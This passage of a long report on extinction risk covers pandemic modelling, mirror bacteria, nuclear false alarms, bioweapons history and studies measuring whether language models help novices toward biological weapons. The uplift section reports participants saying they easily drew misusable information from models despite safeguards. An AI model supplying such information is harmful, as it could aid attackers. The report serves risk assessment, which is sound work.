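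In the "wildfire" scenario, the disease is lethal and frightening. Households can lock down only while others deliver food, water and power and keep order. If too many of those workers die or refuse to work, people leave home to search for supplies and spread the disease further. Fear alone might be enough to cause this collapse, even if the risk of infection was low. Vaccines would probably come too late. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to develop and deliver to a billion people, while Omicron infected nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its first sequencing.

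Gopal and colleagues estimate that three billion people would starve without the workers who make and distribute fertiliser. That would leave about five billion, before counting deaths from the disease and other shortages. Frightened people would also avoid markets and airports, which would slow the spread, and subsistence farmers and fishers would lose least from the collapse.

Changed behaviour is less of an obstacle in the "stealth" scenario, where a virus spreads as fast as SARS-CoV-2 but, like HIV, causes serious illness only years later. People don't isolate because they don't know they have a reason to. Hospitals rarely sequence the viruses of patients with ordinary colds, so Gopal and colleagues think such an infection would almost certainly go unnoticed today. They recommend routine deep sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular disease.

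This scenario comes closest to the equation's assumption that people go on mixing normally. With the R₀ of early SARS-CoV-2, the first wave would still miss about 620 million people, although a virus that circulated for years would have more chances to reach them. To cause extinction, it would also have to kill almost everyone it infected before scientists found a treatment. Once infected people knew they had the virus, they could spend their remaining years looking for a treatment, and some could still have healthy children if the children did not catch it. No known virus combines such a long delay with easy spread through the air.

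A pandemic might also cause extinction indirectly, by making society collapse. If a pandemic killed 95% of humanity, 410 million people would remain. Hunger, violence and other diseases would then have to kill all but about one in 80,000 of them to leave 5,000. Collapse would also stop most flights and ships, making it harder for the original disease to reach the remaining communities. Extinction through a pandemic and the collapse that follows is more plausible than a single disease that kills everyone, but nobody has modelled it well enough to give a probability.

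### Three estimates that disagree

Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless used three methods to try to estimate the annual risk of extinction from engineered disease, and called the results first guesses. The table gives their results, with the survey figure spread evenly over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100.

| Method | Annual risk | Equivalent to about |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 4,600 |
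| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 700,000 |
| Extrapolation from war | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2 million |

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. People who attend such a conference may worry more than most, and nobody had tested how accurate their forecasts were.

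The second estimate began with a risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens, carried out by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The assessment put the annual chance of an accident in the United States causing a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four to cover other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". Assuming one in 100 instead would make the result a hundred times higher.

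The third method assumes that deaths from attacks and wars follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For biological and chemical terrorism that factor is about three, so the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x^(−0.5). For five billion deaths, that chance is about 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly would end in extinction. For wars, they used an exponent of −0.41 and assumed that a new war starts every two years, that bioweapons would account for a tenth of the wars with more than five billion deaths, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

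The formula behind the terrorism figure assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but of the 42 incidents in the paper's data, recorded between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold. But the data also include chemical weapons, which cannot spread from person to person, so the formula might understate the chance that a contagious weapon would kill billions.

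The survey result is roughly 14,000 times the lowest estimate from research accidents. Part of the gap arises because the survey participants could take future technology into account, while the other two methods mostly project past conditions forward. Much of the rest comes from guesses, made without any data, about how often a pandemic or a vast death toll would end in extinction. The other two methods give estimates close to the 1-in-870,000 upper limit for natural extinction, but unlike that limit, those estimates are not supported by a record of survival.

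Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that such uncertainty should not reassure anyone. If there were a 90% chance that the true annual risk was 1 in 100 million and a 10% chance that it was 1 in 10,000, the average risk would be about 1 in 100,000, almost entirely because of the higher estimate. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the probability assigned to the worst case, which nobody knows.

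### What mirror bacteria are

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images but not identical, like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so such an organism could come only from a laboratory.

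No mirror organism exists. Scientists can make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. In December 2024, 38 scientists set out the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They judged that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, an online magazine.

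Their first concern is that the immune system might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. It identifies microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules often do not fit its receptors. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to each other, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might enter the same way and multiply unchecked. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* reported that John Glass, one of the scientists, compared infection to having many immune deficiencies at once.

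The second concern is that mirror bacteria could persist in soil and water. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Most natural antibiotics might also fail against them. Infected animals could carry them to new places. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

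If they are right, the limits that protect humanity from other diseases would matter much less. The final-size equation describes an infection that passes between people and dies out when too few are left to infect. A bacterium that lived in the soil would not need human carriers, so it could reach an island through wildlife even if the island turned away every ship. It might also kill crops and livestock. It would not have to evolve to kill humans, because the danger comes from immune systems generally failing to recognize it.

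### Objections to the mirror-life warning

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so all of this is inferred from the behaviour of individual molecules. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the 300-page technical report behind the warning uses "painstakingly speculative language". However, several of the scientists had a professional interest in finding mirror life safe. Some had shared a $3 million US National Science Foundation grant in 2019 to develop mirror cells, and most of the group say they were sceptical of the danger at first.

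Lack of food might seriously constrain mirror bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says they would begin at a metabolic disadvantage, since many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept this but argue that some nutrients have no handedness, and that many environments, including the bodies of potential hosts, contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. It is unclear whether mirror bacteria could compete with ordinary ones on these nutrients, and the risk to whole ecosystems depends heavily on the answer.

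British government advisers raised the possibility that reversed molecules might also make infection harder, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article. Many pathogens enter cells by attaching to particular molecules on the surface, which a mirror microbe might be unable to do. Adamala and colleagues think it might not need to enter cells if it could grow in the fluids and tissues between them. That seems reasonable for a body with no effective immune response, but how far immunity would fail is uncertain.

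According to the paper, mirror antibiotics, mirror phages and resistant crops could not cover every ecosystem and so would probably not prevent enormous losses, though they might give limited or local protection. That possibility is important for human extinction, because protecting a few thousand people and their food supply might be enough to prevent it. Mirror bacteria could do irreversible damage to the living world without killing everyone, and the paper does not claim that they would cause human extinction.

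### Calls for limits in 2025 and 2026

Scientists warned about mirror life in the journal Science as early as 1992, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The 2024 paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders not support attempts. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory, but the paper described this safeguard as inadequate because evolution or human error could defeat it and others could build versions without it.

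In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in California. The Institut Pasteur held the first international conference on the subject in Paris that June. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund efforts to create mirror organisms. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to the Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life*.

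The main practical disagreement is over where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make longer-lasting medicines. Experts at a roundtable held by the UK's Government Office for Science (2025) warned that a ban on all research described as "mirror life" could stop this useful work. They wanted a clear distinction between components and anything able to replicate itself. Adamala and colleagues would stop research earlier, before anyone had a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, the structure a mirror cell would use to make its proteins.

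In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In its brief, the board suggested a dedicated global forum to define "red lines", according to United Nations University. Neither proposal is binding, and it is unclear whether the Biological Weapons Convention would stop a laboratory that pursued mirror life for peaceful reasons.

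Two people who co-wrote the 2024 paper reported in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. But in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by RAND in July 2026, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn that some scientists may still pursue the work because they reject the concerns or think the risks can be controlled, and that a state might mistake mirror life for a usable weapon. They expect few reliable early warnings, and containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment first succeeds.

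Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend preventing mirror life through international agreement, beginning with talks between the United States and other scientific powers, especially China. They say the United States should promise not to build mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and should keep its own work open, since secrecy could start the race the country is trying to avoid. They also call for monitoring and verification. Adamala and colleagues had already suggested tracking purchases of mirror DNA components. This may be the most practical early check, because anyone trying to build a mirror organism would need specialised materials that few other laboratories use.

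## The historical record of near misses and weapons programmes

Researchers mostly rely on history to estimate the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered epidemic begins. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to become a nuclear war, including the Second World War, the only one that did. The paper does not rate how close the others came, because experts disagree about that.

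### A Soviet submarine off Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, their brigade's chief of staff, was aboard one of them, B-59. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalled temperatures of 50°C, fainting sailors and unreliable contact with Moscow. The officers followed the Cuban missile crisis through snatches of American public radio. US warships hunted the submarines for days and set off small charges to signal them to surface. A lieutenant on one destroyer later said that his crew, annoyed at having only practice charges, had added hand grenades.

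B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October to recharge its batteries. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the officers with searchlights and fired cannon past the hull. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, described what followed to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

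Ketov and three B-59 officers described a launch order, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. One of the officers, Vadim Orlov, placed the crisis before the submarine surfaced. In his account in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky lost his temper underwater, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Arkhipov described a captain too dazzled to give any order, and left out his own role. He had reason to be discreet, since the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. The accounts agree that a captain with a nuclear torpedo and poor contact with Moscow had to judge for himself whether he was under attack.

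### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Software that simulated an attack had somehow entered the live display. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the official explanation given to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, officers noticed within a minute that this did not match the display, and a conference call judged the warning false in under six minutes. Defense Secretary Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

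Other accounts conflict with this. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, reported that bombers and missile forces went on full alert. Newspapers said someone had loaded the wrong training tape, a story the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

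Sources disagree about the date of even the most famous detail. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting an attack, then another reporting 2,200 missiles. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, during another false alarm.

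Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the June alarm in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). A computer chip worth less than 50 cents was inserting the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles. At 2:25 a.m. staff at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, saw two submarine-launched missiles on their display and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes they had ordered crews to start their engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, but officers at the Pentagon opened a conference call at 2:39 and raised it to a more serious level at 2:49. By then, according to a Senate report, staff at every command post believed the data were false. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off anyway. Three days later the fault recurred, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

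Podvig found no reasonable explanation for the delay in ending the alert. The officers were following checklists written on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute. He concluded that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little by itself. His example also weakens the claim that independent sensors always resolve false alarms quickly, because the officers had data from those sensors and still gave weight to the faulty display.

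### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the false alarm. It came at a time of high tension, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He trusted his instinct and knew that the system was patchy, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute.

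Several higher command centres would have assessed the warning after Petrov, and Soviet plans did not call for a launch on a satellite signal alone. The leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Popular accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world therefore overstate his role. Chatham House suggests that he may have prevented a preliminary command, which would have made the system ready to transmit a launch order. That would still have been dangerous, but it would not itself have started a war.

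On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off Norway, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Its path was similar to that of a missile fired from an American submarine, which could have blinded the radars by exploding high above Russia before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the warning crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Within minutes the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

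The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age," while Podvig gave it three out of ten. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and the story reminded the West that Russia was still a nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress there had been some sort of alert, but not a full strategic one.

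Historians draw opposite conclusions from such incidents. A 2014 report from Chatham House argues that the world has been lucky and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have several times prevented disaster. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents since 1945 and argued that the people in charge had nearly always been careful. Both explanations fit the harmless outcomes, so settling the dispute would require knowing whether the same errors would have ended harmlessly with other officers on duty or in the middle of a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense.

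### From incidents to a probability

A near miss helps to estimate the probability of war only if it is known how often such an incident would lead to war. In 1979 and 1980, the US warning system held 1,500 to 2,000 of its lowest-level conference calls a year, and officers judged that fewer than 100 of these events a year might threaten North America. The highest-level call, which includes the president, had never taken place. One could estimate how often alarms would lead to war by multiplying the rate of alarms by the chance that each stage passes the alarm on, but there would be plenty of data for the first stage and none for the decision to launch.

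Baum and colleagues describe a similar calculation by Martin Hellman for a crisis like the one over Cuba:

annual rate of war = λ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Here λ is the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, which Hellman put at 0.06. P₁ is the chance that one of these events does start a crisis, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this grows into a full-scale war. He set P₁ at one third because he counted three possible starting events, of which only the Cuban one became a crisis. He had no data for P₂ and P₃, so he used a range of 10% to 50% for each. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from those two guesses. The historical inputs are also uncertain, since with slightly different luck there might have been one starting event or five.

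A cruder method needs no theory of how wars start. If an event has happened s times in n years, the chance that it happens next year is roughly

p = (s + a) / (n + 2a)

The number a stands for what one believed before seeing any data. Laplace's rule sets it at 1, and a later rule named after Harold Jeffreys sets it at ½. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in an attack in the 81 years since 1945, so Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year, and Jeffreys' gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. The table extends these figures and Hellman's to a century. Hellman's apply only to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis, while the two rules cover any nuclear attack.

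| Method | Chance per year | Per century, at a fixed rate | Per century, lowering the estimate after each quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 70% | 55% |
| Jeffreys' rule | 0.6% | 46% | 33% |
| Hellman, highest guesses | 0.5% | 39% | not calculated |
| Hellman, lowest guesses | 0.02% | 2% | not calculated |

The last column corrects the common mistake of applying the same yearly probability of nuclear war to every year of a century. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a yearly estimate partly reflects uncertainty about the true risk, so someone who says 1% today should give a lower figure after 50 more years without nuclear war. In the post's example, a fixed 5% a year leaves a 0.6% chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century, while a forecaster who starts at 5% and lowers the estimate after each year without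 one gets 17%.

Even after this correction, the 81 years are weak evidence. If the true risk had been 3% a year, the chance of no attack in that time would still have been about one in twelve. If it had been 0.01%, the absence of an attack would have been almost certain. The data count against very high rates but can't distinguish a low rate from a tiny one, and Laplace's answer is double Jeffreys' only because of the choice of a. Both rules also count the week of the B-59 incident the same as a quiet week in the 1990s, because neither week had an attack.

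The absence of a third world war is limited evidence that the risk of large wars has fallen. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reports that five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. But when the risk of war was held constant in simulations, most runs contained a lull at least as long and as peaceful. Deterrence may have reduced the risk after 1945, but the lull alone doesn't prove it. The same model gives a 43% chance that a war within 100 years will cause as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

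None of these percentages is a chance of extinction. A nuclear attack could be a single bomb, and *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* notes that some nuclear wars would fall far short of a worldwide disaster, perhaps because they involved only a few explosions at high altitude. Even the worst published famine estimate leaves about a billion people alive. Turning the 70% into a risk of extinction would mean multiplying it by the chance that an attack becomes a full-scale war and by the chance that such a war kills everyone, and history contains no example of either.

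### Observation selection

The survivorship bias that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined in the natural record also affects the record since 1945. As an invented example, suppose there are 500 planets where extinction is impossible and 500 where it has a 1% chance of happening each year. After 81 years, people remain on all the safe planets and about 220 of the dangerous ones. All 720 inhabited planets have a record with no extinction, whether they are safe or dangerous.

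People disagree about how much a clean record should reassure historians on the surviving planets. If a historian reasons as a random inhabitant of those planets, her chance of living on a safe one rises from 50% to 69%. If she reasons instead that any historian would have seen a clean record, the record carries no information and the chance stays at 50%. On either view, the record is less reassuring than 81 years without a house fire, because a homeowner could have survived a fire to report it.

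Baum and colleagues give this bias as one reason to suspect that nuclear war is more likely than its past frequency implies. The bias is weaker for nuclear war than for extinction, though, because most wars in the climate models would leave billions alive to record them. It distorts a count of near misses even less, since everybody survives those. Secrecy is probably a bigger problem for that count. Bennett, who proposes comparing close calls to learn what makes nuclear use likely, warns that the known list is biased and incomplete because some files are classified, and that the true number is presumably higher.

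### Biological weapons programmes and attacks

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972 and then expanded the programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which covered smallpox, plague and anthrax. Western governments did not grasp its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

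In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Anthrax very rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak did not spread further. The same programme also had smallpox, which does spread between people, and its escape might have caused a longer outbreak.

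Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader prophesied an apocalyptic war, had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, but it is not known to have killed anyone that way. When members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a cult building in 1993, neighbours complained of the smell, but the bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain. The cult then relied on a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

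The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one insider did more harm with a biological weapon than a rich cult did in several years of trying.

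Laboratories have also released pathogens accidentally. In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and she became the last person to die of the disease. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic had ended, and the Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Many virologists think researchers started this pandemic by mistake, through a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It was mild, partly because many older people were already immune.

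### Intent, capability and accident

No one in these cases had both an effective contagious weapon and a wish to kill everyone. The Soviet government had the weapons but wanted its own people to survive a war. Aum's leader expected Armageddon, but his scientists failed to make an effective biological weapon. Whoever sent the anthrax letters had dangerous material but put it in only a handful of envelopes, some with a note advising the reader to take penicillin. Accidents require no hostile intent, so their frequency depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how carefully they work.

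Small attacks provide evidence about how attempts fail. Aum's experience suggests that money and determination are not enough to succeed, and the Soviet case shows that a state can hide a vast programme for years. These cases are a much poorer guide to the chance of an attack on everyone. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used past attacks to estimate how likely terrorists had been to carry out at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. The estimate was 56% for all weapons together but only 2.3% for chemical and biological ones, with a plausible range from zero to 8.5%. The paper urges strong caution about treating these figures as forecasts.

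The number of victims in an anthrax or botulinum toxin attack depends on how much the attacker releases and how many people it reaches directly. Victims of a contagious pathogen can infect others, so the size of past attacks does not limit the size of a future one. Aum Shinrikyo's failure would also offer little reassurance if skill became easier to obtain. The cult had the will and the money, and a recruit from a state laboratory or sufficiently capable software might have supplied some of the knowledge it lacked.

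## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Researchers have tested whether large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could give an attacker the skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. They try to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to a person's chance of success. The comparison group can normally use the internet, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift.

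### Three experimental designs

In a question test, researchers give a model difficult problems and compare its score with that of human experts. They can repeat this cheaply for every new model. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner using the model would ask the right question, spot a wrong answer or be able to do the lab work.

Planning exercises involve people as well as models. Participants write plans for a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without, and experts judge the plans. Nobody carries the plans out, so a plan can score well even if the person who wrote it could never follow it.

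A randomised laboratory trial tests practical skill as well. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without an AI model, then count how many complete real procedures. Participants work with harmless materials, which they do not have to obtain illegally or release. Such trials take months, so developers have often released better models by the time the results appear.

### From attack plans to virology questions

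*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early RAND exercise that is now mainly of historical interest. Small groups played attackers and planned a biological attack, some with an LLM and some with only the internet. RAND concluded that the models of that time did not measurably change the risk. The result depended heavily on who was in each group, which could have hidden a modest effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that neither this exercise nor a second one from the same period was conclusive.

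In April 2025 the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and several partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The virologists still scored well above chance. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones, so guessing would succeed at most once in 16 tries.

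Scores have risen since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. A month later, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models. These scores are not always comparable, because some developers leave out the questions that require images, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. According to that report, the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

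### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without LLMs on three of the four sets that had an expert score. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better than they were.

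The critical commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that the increase was from about 5% correct to about 17%, so novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. Nearly 90% of participants said that, despite the safeguards, they had little difficulty obtaining information that could be misused.

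This is much stronger evidence of uplift than any laboratory study has produced. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

### Novices in a laboratory

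In a pilot study at Los Alamos, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished within two attempts, compared with three of the five with only the internet. The groups were far too small to establish a difference, and experts helped anyone who got stuck. An earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

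*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

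Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit on the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. LLM users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of LLM users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. LLM users also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the procedures.

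LLM users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks, while participants without LLMs became more convinced that they were missing something useful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes among the LLM users would have put them ahead. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

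The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so this interval corresponds to success rates with LLMs from under 2% to about 17%. The data are compatible with LLMs either greatly reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

The trial was small for the effect it was meant to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but the tasks proved far harder than expected. They later calculated that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

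After seeing the low success rates, the team combined all five tasks to use more of the data in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each size of effect is. They estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect was positive. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a fivefold one looks unlikely for these models and users.

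A modest benefit on each task could make a large difference over a whole project. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success, which leaves less than a 1% chance of completing them all. If AI makes one step certain, the overall chance only doubles, to 1.6%. If it raises every step to 70%, the overall chance rises about tenfold, to 8%. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows why it matters whether AI helps with every step or only with the reading.

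The trial left out several of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials and never combined the tasks into one continuous project, so an unaided novice would probably do worse outside the trial. But participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer.

### Why the result does not speak for 2026 models

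Most of the trial took place before the release of GPT-5, and the models that participants used are now more than a year old. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts for SecureBio and RAND to see what had gone wrong. They focused on one task that began with choices a person could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 LLM users as choosing correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so poor laboratory work seemed to have stopped most of them.

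According to their notebooks, many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 41%, compared with 21% among all 56. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and give better answers to poorly worded questions.

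This weakens the view that novices will fail for lack of hands-on skill however good the advice becomes. But the 29 who chose well may also have been the more able participants, so better advice might not have been enough for the others to succeed. Only a new trial could settle that, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

### The developers' own ratings

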